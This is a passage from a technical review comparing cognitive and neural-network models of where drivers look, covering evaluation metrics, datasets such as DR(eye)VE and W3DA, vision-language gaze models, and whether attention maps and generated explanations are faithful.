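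Kotseruba and Tsotsos also tried adding the car's route, which made the overall result slightly worse (0.97 instead of 0.95 in that comparison). "Route" here means the positions the car passed through during the input video. At 50 km/h, half a second of driving is a line about seven metres long, which shows the car's speed and direction but not the turn ahead. The experiment did not test the planned route from a navigation system, which would contain that turn.

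Most surprisingly, a version that received the map but no video scored 1.14 (lower is better), compared with 1.07 for the video-only network in the same paper and 1.21 for ViNet, a general video saliency network trained on the same data. A network can therefore do well on this dataset, DR(eye)VE, without detecting any road users. Kotseruba and Tsotsos point out that nearly half of its videos show countryside or night driving with little traffic, where the shape of the road largely determines where people look.

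On BDD-A, where traffic is heavier, the map-only version had a much higher error than the video-only network (1.57 against 1.04). Adding task information to the video barely helped, lowering the error to 1.02 with the labels and 1.01 with the map. Kotseruba and Tsotsos note that BDD-A clips last ten seconds and centre on braking, so drivers are mostly reacting to events, and many clips end before a planned manoeuvre is complete.

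Another possible reason is how BDD-A was recorded. Its gaze data come from viewers in a laboratory who had not planned the journey. They did not know the driver's next turn, which the label gives to the network, so the turn had little chance to influence where they looked.

### Inferring rewards from gaze

MEDIRL, which Baee and colleagues presented in 2021, treats looking as a series of choices. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would make a person's observed actions likely. According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, it covers tasks such as merging, staying in lane and braking. Several networks extract objects and their proximity, lanes, traffic lights and brake lights from the video. The model combines these cues with data from the car to describe the current situation, and learns to predict which area the driver would fixate next.

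The name refers to the maximum entropy form of this method. In its basic version, the probability of a series of looks rises exponentially with their total reward:

P(series of looks) ∝ exp(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

Here each r is the reward for one look. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that braking drivers look next at the brake lights ahead 60% of the time, at the open road 30% and at a billboard 10%. For this single choice, rewards of 1.8, 1.1 and 0 reproduce those shares. Over a longer series, the program also has to account for the looks that each choice leads to. A neural network computes the rewards from the situation, so the same brake lights can have a high reward when the driver is following a car and a low one when the driver is merging.

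Johnson and colleagues hoped to infer priorities from gaze in a similar way, but rewards mean something different in the cognitive models. Sprague and Ballard's simulated walker earned rewards for walking well, so a look was valuable only for the information it supplied.

Inverse reinforcement learning assigns reward to a look regardless of what caused it. If the billboard became brighter and drew 30% of looks, its inferred reward would rise even though the billboard was no more useful to the driver. A high inferred reward therefore shows that drivers tend to look at something in that situation, which is weaker evidence of importance than the term "reward" suggests.

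MEDIRL does add a mechanism, because it represents gaze as a sequence of choices that depend on the situation. But Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe the situation as data from the car and visual context, with no separate quantity for the driver's uncertainty. A model with explicit uncertainty can predict that accelerator noise will make drivers who care about their speed check the speedometer more, as Sullivan and colleagues found. A model whose reward was learned from ordinary driving would probably need recordings of drivers coping with the noise to make the same prediction.

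### A saliency map inside a simulated driver

Researchers can also start from a cognitive model and add image processing. *Integrating the Saliency Map with Distract-R to Assess Driver Distraction* (Lee, 2014) does this for displays inside the car. Distract-R, a tool by Salvucci, lets designers test a display on a simulated ACT-R driver. The original version assumed that drivers already know where every button is and finish each task in a single glance. Neither assumption fits someone searching a crowded screen for a restaurant.

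Lee added a bottom-up saliency map much like the one designed by Itti and colleagues. A second map marks where the driver expects to find the item. The model combines them with a weight w between 0 and 1:

activation = w × saliency + (1 − w) × expectation

The simulated driver attends to the highest peak and checks whether the right item is there. If it isn't, the driver moves on to the next peak. Distract-R uses the time this takes as its search time.

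To decide when the simulated driver should look back at the road, Lee recorded 12 people in a driving simulator. They followed another vehicle at 60 mph while searching a touch screen for one of 12 buttons. The farther the car was from the centre of the lane when they last saw the road, the shorter their longest glances at the screen tended to be. Lane position explained 34% of the variation in these long glances. In the joined model, lane position limits how long the next glance can last, so the simulated driver can break off a search and resume it later.

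Lee set up the model using half of the participants and tested it on the other half. The model's error for total glance time was 0.62, the same as when one half of the participants was used to predict the other. The model also reproduced an interaction between the two maps. Highlighting affected search time when the buttons were scattered across the screen, but had no significant effect when they were grouped by type and people knew where to look.

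Other predictions were less accurate. In the scattered layout, the model predicted that highlighting the right button would save time, but participants gained no significant benefit. They also split their searches into more glances than the simulated driver did.

This model has the most explicit cognitive mechanism of those that combine the two traditions, with separate rules for where to search and when to stop. But the test involved only six people and one type of display. Lee's saliency map was designed by hand rather than trained on recorded gaze, so the model does not combine the traditions in the usual sense. A learned gaze map could replace Lee's in the equation, although one trained on road video would be of little use for a touch screen.

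### Who wrote the reasons

Language models make it possible to train a network on explanations as well as gaze. LLada, by Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Where, What, Why*, produces a gaze map, names what the driver is looking at and gives a reason for each look. Existing driver-gaze datasets contained no such reasons, so the researchers created a dataset called W3DA:

1. They took gaze recordings from DR(eye)VE, *Look Both Ways*, BDD-A and DADA-2000, and selected 69,980 frames in which the scene or people's gaze had changed noticeably.
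2. They laid each gaze map over its frame as a grey mask and gave the result to Qwen-VL-Max, a vision-language model. For ordinary and critical driving, they also supplied facts such as the weather, the car's speed, its manoeuvre and who had right of way.
3. Their instructions asked the model to imagine driving, count the attended regions, name them and give a reason for each, starting with "To".
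4. Human experts then checked the answers. They removed objects that were not there and corrected reasons that did not fit the scene, traffic rules or ordinary driving intuition.

A language model drafted the reasons and experts edited them. The people whose eye movements the researchers had recorded were not involved, so the reasons are informed guesses about what those people were thinking.

The instructions also favour guesses that make the driver's gaze seem sensible. A driver may glance at the billboard out of boredom, but an answer that begins with "To" has to give the glance a purpose. Palazzi and colleagues, by contrast, allowed for inattention when they classified unusual looks in DR(eye)VE. For the accident videos, the instructions could include the type and cause of the upcoming accident. The viewers did not have that information, so a reason written with it may imply that they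 foresaw the accident.

LLada works from a single image and a text description of the driving context. An image encoder turns the image into features, which a language model with about seven billion weights processes together with the text. The language model outputs a written answer and a special marker. The numbers that represent this marker become the query for cross-attention, much as the facts about the manoeuvre do in SCOUT, and further layers produce the gaze map. During training, errors in the map and in the written answer both change the weights, so the language model has to learn to support both.

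Zhou and colleagues found that training the network to name the attended objects improved its gaze maps, and training it to give reasons improved them further. Its written answers became much worse when it no longer had to predict a map.

These results support the claim that training on words helps, but they do not show that LLada has learned the driver's reasoning. The object names in W3DA come from the gaze maps, so the network learns from the same gaze data twice, once as a bright patch and once as a word such as "pedestrian". That could easily help it learn which object in the patch mattered. The written reasons may add knowledge about traffic from Qwen-VL-Max and the experts. Training another version on reasons taken from the wrong frames would show whether their content matters or any extra text would help.

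The context makes comparisons with other networks harder to interpret. By KL divergence, LLada predicted gaze on W3DA better than ten other models, most of which used only images. The reported tests removed the map, the names or the reasons, but not the context. Some of LLada's lead may therefore come from facts about the drive or from its large language model's pretraining.

FSDAM (Hamid et al., 2025) also predicts gaze maps and explanations together, but aims to learn from only a few annotated examples. *From Scene to Object* reports that it predicted gaze in safety-critical scenes about as well as LLada. If a few examples are enough, much of the useful knowledge probably comes from the model's earlier training on images and text. The comparison with LLada cannot separate the benefit of this training from the benefit of producing explanations.

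### Linking words to objects

A network can generate the text "watch the crossing pedestrian" while its gaze map highlights something else. *From Scene to Object* attributes this partly to the labels in W3DA. Because the whole street was still visible behind the mask, the vision-language model that wrote the labels sometimes described prominent objects that nobody had looked at.

The paper's network, DualGaze-VLM, uses a revised set of labels. A newer Qwen model first has to find the bright areas in the gaze map, and only then names the objects in those places. Another program, SAM3, outlines each named object in the image. The software then calculates the average gaze inside each outline:

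average gaze = total gaze inside the outline / number of pixels inside it

The software keeps outlines in which the average gaze is above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If no candidate outline for an object meets that threshold, the software keeps the one with the highest average, or leaves the label blank if that average is zero. Across the dataset, average gaze inside the outlines rose from 0.18 to 0.30. This is weak evidence of better labels, because the software selected the outlines by the same measure.

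DualGaze-VLM then learns to produce one gaze map for the whole scene and a separate map for each object it describes. For an object map, the query comes from the language model's internal state at the first word of the description. A gate multiplies each type of visual feature by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the query and a summary of the image. When the description is about a pedestrian, for example, the gate can weaken features that respond to lane markings.

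The researchers trained four versions to test the gate and the revised labels, and compared their object maps. For similarity, which measures the overlap between two maps, higher is better:

| Labels | Gate | KL divergence | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original W3DA | No | 2.368 | 0.212 |
| Original W3DA | Yes | 2.369 | 0.217 |
| Revised | No | 2.325 | 0.217 |
| Revised | Yes | 2.280 | 0.239 |

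The gate made almost no difference to the KL divergence with the original labels, but with the revised labels it reduced the divergence by about 2% and increased similarity by about 10%. *From Scene to Object* gives the plausible explanation that the gate cannot learn to follow words that name the wrong objects. However, the version with both the gate and the revised labels had the lowest score of the four versions on one of the other measures.

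All four versions use a language model and take their queries from its text, so the experiment measures the value of the gate and the revised labels but not of language itself. To measure that, the researchers would need to train the same image network without text and compare maps of the whole scene, which this experiment did not cover.

For those whole-scene maps, DualGaze-VLM also has an advantage unrelated to language. In its training, errors in places where people rarely look count up to 15 times as much as errors where they look most. A similar weighting produced almost half of SCOUT's overall gain, so this may account for some of DualGaze-VLM's lead over earlier networks.

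The researchers also asked 20 people to judge whether gaze maps came from a human or the network. Each person saw 60 recorded maps and 60 generated ones. They accepted 88% of the generated maps as human, but only 56% of the recorded ones. *From Scene to Object* treats this as evidence that the generated maps are realistic, but if the two kinds of map were indistinguishable, people should have accepted both about equally often. The judges were told to consider whether each map fitted the logic of a real driver, and they may have rejected recorded maps because real drivers sometimes look at things for no good reason.

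## Which family predicts gaze more accurately?

Researchers usually test cognitive models on dwell times or glance lengths and networks on gaze maps, so published scores do not show which family predicts gaze more accurately. Networks have become much better at predicting gaze maps, but their average scores mostly reflect straight driving. Their errors are often two or three times as large when drivers turn or give way.

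### What the scores measure

KL divergence rises most when people look where the network assigned almost no probability. Suppose 30% of recorded gaze falls on a pedestrian. If the network assigns the pedestrian 10%, that region adds 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.33 to the divergence. If it assigns 0.1%, the region adds 1.71. Probability assigned to a place where nobody looks raises the divergence only because it leaves less for the places where people do look.

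KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few predictions that put almost no probability where drivers looked can dominate an average. Programs also add a tiny constant to the prediction to avoid dividing by zero, and the size of that constant affects the score. When Kotseruba and Tsotsos scored one pair of maps from DR(eye)VE with three commonly used constants, a reliable program gave KL divergences of 3.5, 5.1 and 9.9.

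The correlation coefficient (CC) measures how closely the predicted map P and the recorded map G rise and fall together from pixel to pixel:

CC = covariance(P, G) / (σ(P) × σ(G))

Here σ is a map's standard deviation. The correlation is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for maps with no linear relationship. According to *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), correlation treats false positives and false negatives alike, so missing the pedestrian counts as much as wrongly highlighting the billboard.

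Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) is the average value of the predicted map at the exact points people fixated, after the map has been rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 2 means that the predicted values at those points were, on average, two standard deviations above the map's mean. High predicted values elsewhere lower the score because they make the fixated points stand out less.

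AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a fixated pixel has a higher predicted value than a pixel nobody fixated. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Only the order of the values matters, so small false values spread across the image barely lower the score. Zhou and colleagues tested DeepGaze IIE, a general saliency network, on safety-critical driving. Its AUC was 0.93, almost as good as the 0.94 of ERFNet, a network trained on driver gaze. But its KL divergence was worse, at 2.51 against 1.59 for ERFNet. On a second version of AUC, which chooses the comparison pixels differently, DeepGaze IIE scored only 0.59.

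None of these four measures corrects for centre bias. Shuffled AUC does, by comparing the fixated points with points that people fixated in other images, as *Saliency Prediction with External Knowledge* (2020) explains. A model that always predicts the centre of the image then scores no better than chance. Shuffled AUC would be useful for driving, but neither Kotseruba and Tsotsos's benchmark nor the main papers using W3DA report it.

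### Scoring well by always predicting the road ahead

Consider an invented model that makes the same prediction in every frame. For simplicity, all the turns are to the left.

| | Ahead | Left | Right | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction in every frame | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Recorded gaze, straight road | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Recorded gaze, turning left | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

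On a straight road the prediction is exact, so the KL divergence is 0. In a turn, the values for the right and the mirror still match, and the other two give

KL = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) = −0.19 + 1.36 = 1.17 nats

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If 93% of frames show straight driving, the average divergence is only 0.07 × 1.17 = 0.08 nats. The average correlation is 0.91, although it is −0.33 in turns.

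Suppose a second model always predicts 0.5 for the road ahead and 0.3 for the left. Neither model has information about when the car is turning, but the second assigns a higher probability to the left, where the driver may look during a turn.

| Model | Straight road | Left turn | Average, 93% straight | Average, equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 ahead, 0.1 left | 0.00 | 1.17 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
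| 0.5 ahead, 0.3 left | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

The usual average ranks the first model higher, even though its error in turns is almost three times the second model's. Giving the two situations equal weight reverses the ranking. The usual average also explains how a fixed map of average gaze scored close to Palazzi and colleagues' full network.

The same example shows why a cognitive model's R² can't be compared with a network's KL divergence. Over the whole drive, 66% of the recorded gaze is ahead, 14% is to the left and 10% is in each of the other two areas. A line fitted between the first model's four predictions and these four totals has an R² of 0.99, even though the model was badly wrong in every turn, because turns hardly affect the totals.

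An R² from a fitted line also doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size. A model that predicted 40% for the road ahead and 20% for each other area would get the same 0.99, because fitting the line rescales the predictions.

When SEEV reached an R² above 0.90 with two areas, it had captured how drivers' overall division of time between them changed across conditions. A gaze map on W3DA has 65,536 pixels, and each frame gets its own score. A KL divergence of 1.2 on that task cannot be compared with an R² of 0.90.

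### Average scores on real roads

Kotseruba and Tsotsos's benchmark shows the effect of straight driving in real recordings. In DR(eye)VE, the car was going straight in 93% of frames. The table gives the KL divergence of three networks on the corrected data. ViNet is a general network, tested here after training on DR(eye)VE, while ADA and the DR(eye)VE network were designed to predict drivers' gaze.

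| Situation | ViNet | ADA | DR(eye)VE network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frames | 1.21 | 1.33 | 2.13 |
| Keeping lane and speed | 0.96 | 1.09 | 1.58 |
| Slowing down | 1.33 | 1.43 | 2.68 |
| Turning or changing lane at steady speed | 1.76 | 2.65 | 4.18 |
| Turning or changing lane while changing speed | 2.08 | 2.57 | 4.27 |
| Stopped | 2.43 | 2.40 | 3.38 |
| Junction without lights, right of way | 1.30 | 1.45 | 2.30 |
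| Junction without lights, yielding | 2.58 | 4.07 | 7.68 |

When drivers keep their lane and speed, they look mostly at the vanishing point or the car in front, and all three networks predict their gaze most accurately. ViNet's error more than doubles when drivers turn or change lane while changing speed, and is 2.7 times as high when they yield at a junction without lights. The type of junction cannot explain the higher error when yielding, because ViNet's error at the same type of junction is only 1.30 when drivers have right of way.

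These differences almost disappear in the averages. ADA is 0.12 behind ViNet across all frames, but 1.49 behind when drivers yield at junctions without lights. Turns and lane changes make up about 7% of frames, so a network that reduced its error by one point on all of them would improve its average by only 0.07.

Some of the prediction error during turns may be unavoidable, because drivers often look outside the frame, and another driver at the same junction might have looked somewhere else.

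KL divergence can also favour a network whose maps correlate less with drivers' gaze. When drivers yielded at junctions without traffic lights, DeepGaze II, a general image network with no training on driving, scored 4.81, far better than the DR(eye)VE network's 7.68. But its maps had a correlation of only 0.06 with the drivers' gaze, compared with 0.23 for the DR(eye)VE network. DeepGaze II probably scored better because its maps give a little probability to almost every place. The DR(eye)VE network concentrated its predictions, often in the wrong places.

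### General saliency networks

Kotseruba and Tsotsos also compared general saliency networks with networks designed for driving. Here are some of their results across all frames of the corrected data. Lower is better for KL divergence, and higher is better for the other measures. Similarity is the sum, over all pixels, of the smaller of the two maps' values.

| Network | KL divergence | Correlation | NSS | Similarity |
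|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGaze II, no driving training | 2.52 | 0.30 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| ViNet, no driving training | 1.37 | 0.59 | 2.21 | 0.40 |
| ViNet, trained on DR(eye)VE | 1.21 | 0.66 | 1.99 | 0.48 |
| ADA | 1.33 | 0.68 | 2.00 | 0.51 |
| DR(eye)VE network | 2.13 | 0.67 | 2.01 | 0.56 |

The general networks that process single images did poorly without training on driving recordings. ViNet, which processes video, had a lower KL divergence than the DR(eye)VE network even without this training. Training reduced ViNet's KL divergence from 1.37 to 1.21 overall, and from 3.95 to 2.58 for yielding at junctions without lights. A network designed for driving therefore has no clear advantage over a good general one trained on the same recordings.

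Which network is most accurate depends on the measure. Trained ViNet leads on KL divergence, ADA on correlation, untrained ViNet on NSS, and the DR(eye)VE network on similarity.

One of the benchmark's largest reported gains also needs checking. The video-only version of SCOUT has an NSS of 3.89, almost double trained ViNet's 1.99, but a slightly lower correlation (0.63 against 0.66). Kotseruba and Tsotsos suggest that SCOUT extracts better features from the video. It seems odd that better features would almost double one score and lower the other, so they may have calculated NSS slightly differently for the two networks.

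### Scores on W3DA in 2025 and 2026

Several newer papers test their models on LLada's dataset, W3DA, which groups frames into normal driving, safety-critical situations and accidents. *FSDAM* (2025) reports that its model can learn from only 90 samples, whereas LLada trained on about 40,000 frames. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2026) report the best results in *FocusDrive*, whose main aim is to plan a car's path. The table shows KL divergence, where lower is better.

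| Model | Published | Normal | Safety-critical | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itti's conspicuity model | 1998 | 3.22 | 2.81 | 3.34 |
| ERFNet, images only | 2017 | 1.98 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| LLada | June 2025 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.93 |
| FSDAM | November 2025 | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.84 |
| DualGaze-VLM | April 2026 | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.70 |
| FocusDrive | September 2026 | 1.14 | 0.96 | 1.56 |

FocusDrive uses a vision-language model with about two billion weights, fewer than LLada's seven billion. The model scores each patch of the image by how well it matches what the text is about to refer to, and a small network turns these scores into a gaze map. FocusDrive's error is 7% lower than LLada's in normal driving, 22% lower in safety-critical situations and 19% lower in accidents. Its correlations with recorded gaze in these conditions are 0.64, 0.67 and 0.52, respectively. DualGaze-VLM has a higher similarity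 score in safety-critical situations, at 0.55 against FocusDrive's 0.51.

The improvement is substantial and is largest in the situations that matter most for safety. Small differences between models mean less. The later papers list exactly the scores that Zhou and colleagues published for older models, so those models were probably not run again. DualGaze-VLM and FocusDrive use a revised dataset with about 61,700 frames, down from nearly 70,000 in the original. Unlike ERFNet, FocusDrive also receives a written description of the scene.

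The "normal" frames in this table exclude many easy ones, such as ordinary driving on a straight road, because they were selected for a change in the scene or gaze. LLada scored 1.04 on the complete DR(eye)VE test set and 1.22 on the normal frames of W3DA. This difference is consistent with the selected frames being harder, although the normal group also contains another dataset.

On the complete test sets of DR(eye)VE, BDD-A and DADA-2000, LLada had a lower KL divergence than every network trained on just one of them. Its lead on DR(eye)VE is hard to interpret because the comparison includes Palazzi and colleagues' original score, which depends heavily on the program used to calculate it. LLada had a slightly lower correlation than FBLNet, an earlier network, on BDD-A (0.60 against 0.64) and DADA-2000 (0.48 against 0.50).

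The W3DA comparisons don't include a fixed map of average gaze as a baseline, so it is unclear how well a model could do by always highlighting the centre. This matters because *From Scene to Object* shows that gaze in the training data is still heavily concentrated on the road ahead. In normal driving, DualGaze-VLM scored 0.01 worse than LLada. The paper attributes this to training that counteracts the bias, which may be true, but the difference is too small to need an explanation.

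Almost every model scores worse on accident videos. *From Scene to Object* attributes this to watermarks on the videos, lens distortion and different camera heights. The recorded gaze maps may also contribute, because those in DADA-2000 do not pool gaze over time and may be more concentrated than the others. If so, a slightly misplaced prediction produces a larger KL divergence, even if the network is no worse at recognising what matters.

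### Asking a general model where drivers look

The best scores on W3DA come from models trained on recorded gaze. It would take less work to ask a general vision-language model where a driver would look, and at first sight this works very well. Wu, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Qwen, on 1,423 driving frames in *Towards Physics-informed Spatial Intelligence with Human Priors*. The best, a Qwen model with seven billion weights, had a KL divergence of 0.07 and a correlation of 0.95.

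Wu and colleagues tested how well each model could predict the next gaze map from the recorded maps for the previous five frames. When they inspected the outputs, they found that the two best models had only averaged the five maps. Most of the others added steps such as blurring or edge detection, and did worse. Averaging works well partly because each recorded map accumulates gaze over six consecutive frames, so neighbouring maps probably share most of their data. A model could therefore score this well without processing the street scene.

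*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence. It found that general models with no gaze training prioritize much the same places as people do when searching an image for a target, even when the target is absent. This could be useful in driving, where people check the gap behind a parked bus before anyone steps out of it. But according to the paper, the models would need to be tested on moving scenes before being used for driving.

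Hamid, Akbar and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Modeling of Driver Attention Shifts with a Vision-Language Model*, used a model to describe in words how drivers' attention shifted in BDD-A. Its descriptions came closer to the reference answers after further training on 80 examples refined by experts. The scores measure agreement between texts, including whether they mention the same objects, so a model could score well for naming the right pedestrian and still produce a poor gaze map.

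### What existing comparisons leave out

Neither Kotseruba and Tsotsos's benchmark nor the W3DA tables include a cognitive model. Itti's model performs poorly on W3DA, with correlations below 0.1. This is evidence against conspicuity as an explanation of drivers' gaze, but only weak evidence about either family.

Xu et al. (2017), in *What has been missed for predicting human attention in viewing driving clips?*, reached a similar result with six conspicuity models. They showed 30 three-second driving clips to 35 students and scored predictions by their distance from the students' average gaze position. Random points scored between 0.46 and 0.49 out of 1, while each student's gaze scored about 0.83 against the average of the others. All six models scored between these two levels.

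The students' gaze stayed closer to the centre than the models predicted, which explains part of the gap. Playing a clip backwards also changed where people looked, but the models' predictions for each frame changed little. The students were watching clips rather than driving, so 0.83 is not a limit for predicting drivers' gaze. Still, a human score like this shows how much a model could improve, and the gaze-map benchmarks do not report one.

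Johnson and colleagues came closer to comparing the families, but neither of the rivals to their soft barrier model had learned from recorded gaze.

Data-driven and combined models have much stronger evidence than purely cognitive models for predicting where people look in a picture. The evidence for predicting how long a driver looks at a display, which road video does not show, comes from cognitive models such as Kujala and Salvucci's.

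### A fair test

A fair test would need predictions that both families can make. It could work like this:

1. Researchers record drivers' gaze on the same routes, with cameras that also cover the side roads, mirrors and displays. They use some drives to train the networks and set the cognitive models' parameters, and test both on other drivers.
2. Both kinds of model receive the planned manoeuvre, the right of way and the positions of other road users from the same detection program.
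3. Every quarter of a second, each model gives a probability for each area, such as the road ahead, the road to the left, a mirror, the display or a particular motorcycle. For a gaze map, the researchers add up the probability inside each area. The network also needs extra outputs for the mirrors and the display.
4. The models receive no recorded gaze during the test. Each one has to generate its own sequence of looks, so it cannot succeed by copying the driver's last few glances.
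5. The researchers score each manoeuvre separately and then give all manoeuvres equal weight. They also compare the lengths of glances and the gaps between them.

A driver looks at one area at a time, so the KL divergence reduces to −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave that area. If the driver looks left, a model that gave the left a probability of 0.7 scores 0.36, and one that gave it 0.1 scores 2.30. To keep the scores comparable, the researchers would have to set a minimum probability in advance, because giving zero to an area the driver then looked at, even once, would make the average infinite.

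The test also needs simple baselines. One would always predict the average shares of gaze, and another would predict the average shares for each manoeuvre. In the four-cell example, the second would be exactly right in every frame without modelling the driver's mind or processing images. A third comparison, with other drivers on the same route, would show how much of the remaining error comes from differences between people.

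Networks such as SCOUT would probably predict the timing of glances poorly, because SCOUT has no record of earlier glances. Cognitive models would probably predict gaze poorly where several road users compete for the driver's attention, as SEEV did at intersections. A single overall score could hide both weaknesses, so the researchers would have to report accuracy for gaze location and glance timing separately.

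## Which family can explain its predictions?

Cognitive models are easier to explain, because a person can follow the calculation from the assumptions to the predicted glance. But the assumptions about the driver may be wrong, and different parameter settings can produce the same glances. Data-driven models produce gaze maps that people can check against the scene, and some also generate written explanations. Tests of driving models that generate such explanations suggest that a plausible explanation may have little to do with what the model does.

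### Three meanings of "interpretable"

A model is readable if a person can tell what each of its parts stands for. SEEV is readable because its expectancy term stands for how often the driver expects something new. SalM2 is a very small network, but nobody can say what each of its roughly 80,000 weights stands for.

People also call a model interpretable if it gives a reason for a glance, such as "the driver was unsure of the car's speed". Finally, they may mean that the explanation is faithful to the calculation that produced the prediction.

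LLada gives reasons in plain English, but its seven billion weights can't be interpreted, and its reasons may not be faithful to how it reached its prediction. SEEV's explanations are faithful because they describe the calculation that produced the prediction. For example, SEEV may predict that drivers will look at a display more because the expectancy rating in its calculation went up.

A faithful explanation describes how the model reached its prediction, which may differ from why the driver looked. In the dial experiments, a model based on learned expectations could predict how often people looked at each pointer, although much of the effect came from motion in peripheral vision. The model's explanation would have been faithful to its calculation but partly wrong about why people looked at the pointers.

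### Changing one number

A named parameter lets researchers predict the effect of a change before they test it. In the earlier SEEV example, updating a display more often raised its predicted share of looking from 13% to 28%. If drivers in an experiment looked at the display no more than before, researchers would know which assumption to question.

The active inference model allows a similar calculation. Engström and colleagues lowered the simulated driver's preference for looking at the road by three units. In any single time step, the driver would then look at the road instead of the phone only if the information gained or danger avoided was worth three units more than before. This explains why the driver tolerated more uncertainty before looking up.

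Researchers can also change a network's inputs, for example by switching the next manoeuvre given to SCOUT from "straight on" to "left", and compare the gaze maps. But they would have to run the network to find out how the map changes, because no stated rule connects the manoeuvre to the map.

Predictions are most convincing when researchers cannot adjust them afterwards. Kujala and Salvucci's model passed such a test for total looking time when it was applied to a second experiment with the same settings. Cassavaugh and colleagues' intersection ratings, which came from a separate group of drivers, failed a test of this kind. Because the ratings were readable, though, part of the failure could be traced to the ambulance.

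### Different weights, same looks

The main objection to cognitive models is that a modeller who sets the weights by hand can fit many patterns. A related problem is identifiability, which is whether the data can determine the weights at all. In SEEV they cannot, as the formula shows when the two weights in its last term are written together:

P(A) = sS − efEF + (ex × v)(EX × V)

The weights ex and v affect the score only through their product. Setting ex to 2 and v to 3 gives the same predictions as setting them to 6 and 1, although the first pair seems to describe a driver who cares more about value and the second a driver guided mostly by expectancy. Multiplying s, ef and this product by the same number also leaves the predictions unchanged, because the modeller divides each score by the total. Shares of looking time can therefore determine at most two ratios, not four separate weights.

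The ratings have the same problem. In the earlier example, the display had an expectancy of 2 and a value of 1. An expectancy of 1 and a value of 2 would also give it 13% of the looking time. Experiments can sometimes separate the two, depending on what the faster display does to expectancy:

| Original ratings of the display | Original share | Share if expectancy rises by 3 | Share if expectancy doubles |
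|---|---|---|---|
| Expectancy 2, value 1 | 13% | 28% | 24% |
| Expectancy 1, value 2 | 13% | 38% | 24% |

If faster updates add a fixed amount to expectancy, the two explanations predict different results. If they double it, the explanations remain indistinguishable.

In the soft barrier model of Johnson and colleagues, a driver may check the speedometer because uncertainty is high or because the threshold is low. Suppose one driver's uncertainty after t seconds is √t and the threshold is 1, while another driver's uncertainty is 2√t and the threshold is 3. After four seconds, uncertainty exceeds the threshold by 1 for both drivers, so the model predicts the same chance of a look at the speedometer. After one second the differences are 0 and −1, and after nine seconds they are 2 and 3. The timing of many looks can therefore separate explanations that a single look cannot. Sullivan and colleagues'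 experiment also helps separate them because it varied noise and priority independently.

Researchers can check a fitting method with a parameter-recovery test. They simulate a driver's glances using known parameter values, fit the model to those glances and see whether they get the original values back. If they don't, a "priority" fitted to a real driver's gaze means little. A good match with human data can't replace this test, because nobody knows the true parameter values for a real driver.

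Modellers can also set fewer parameters by hand. In the model of Jokinen et al., the pattern of glances emerges from the tasks, the limits of human attention and the driver's uncertainty, so the modeller does not set glance lengths directly. The modeller still has to choose how much reward each task brings, and a different choice would produce different glances.

### What a gaze map explains

An engineer can lay a gaze map over a video frame and see at once whether it covers the pedestrian, which is an advantage over a model that reports only "35% to the left". But the map doesn't explain why the network predicts that drivers will look there. If the map is bright over the pedestrian, the network may have learned to recognise people near kerbs, or it may have learned only that drivers often look at that part of the image before a turn.

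Written reasons may not fill this gap, because a language model drafted the training reasons without asking the drivers. The reasons in W3DA average 24 words, and Zhou and colleagues give the example of a driver who watches an oncoming cyclist at an intersection for safety. A reader can check that the cyclist exists and that the gaze map covers the cyclist, but the reason could still be made up.

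LLada's language model writes the text and also guides the gaze map, but this does not guarantee that a particular reason in the text affects the map produced with it. One could test this directly by keeping the image the same, changing the reason from "to check whether the pedestrian will cross" to "to read the billboard", and seeing whether the bright area on the map moves.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves a model's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. LLada's gaze maps improved when its training included reasons, which is evidence that the reasons are functional but not that they are faithful.

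### Removing what a network attends to

Removing part of an image is the most direct way to find out whether a network uses it. Kim and Canny (2017) did this in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* with a network that predicts steering from road video. Its attention layer weights each of 200 cells in the image, and a cell with almost no weight has little influence on the steering.

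The attention layer had little effect on steering accuracy. On one dataset, the average error was 2.54 degrees without it and between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with it, depending on a training setting. Kim and Canny then grouped the parts of the image with high attention weights into regions, zeroed the pixels in one region at a time and measured how much worse the steering prediction became. Removing a region had no significant effect for 62% of the regions on one dataset and 58% on another. A passenger shown the raw attention map would have believed that the car was responding to many things that did not influence its steering.

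Removing regions one at a time can miss influences. If the lane markings on both sides give the same information, removing either one may not change the network's prediction, so both will look irrelevant. A black patch covering the removed region is also unlike anything on a normal road, so the network may react to the patch itself.

Explaining where a driver looks, rather than how they steer, raises a further difficulty. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb may not affect the car's path yet, but a careful driver still looks. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) calls such a pedestrian "dormant", to distinguish them from a green light that is affecting the car now and a parked car that has no plausible effect. Kim and Canny's test would probably discard the dormant pedestrian along with the parked car. For a gaze network, the better test is to remove the pedestrian and see whether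 the gaze map changes.

Some attention maps are too unclear to test. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that adding a standard attention layer to ChauffeurNet, another driving network, produced vague maps that did not make the network easier to interpret.

### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers in natural language processing had a similar debate about whether attention weights explain a network's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks that classify texts and answer questions. They reasoned that if the weights explain the output, words with high weights should also rank as important by other measures, and changing the weights should change the output.

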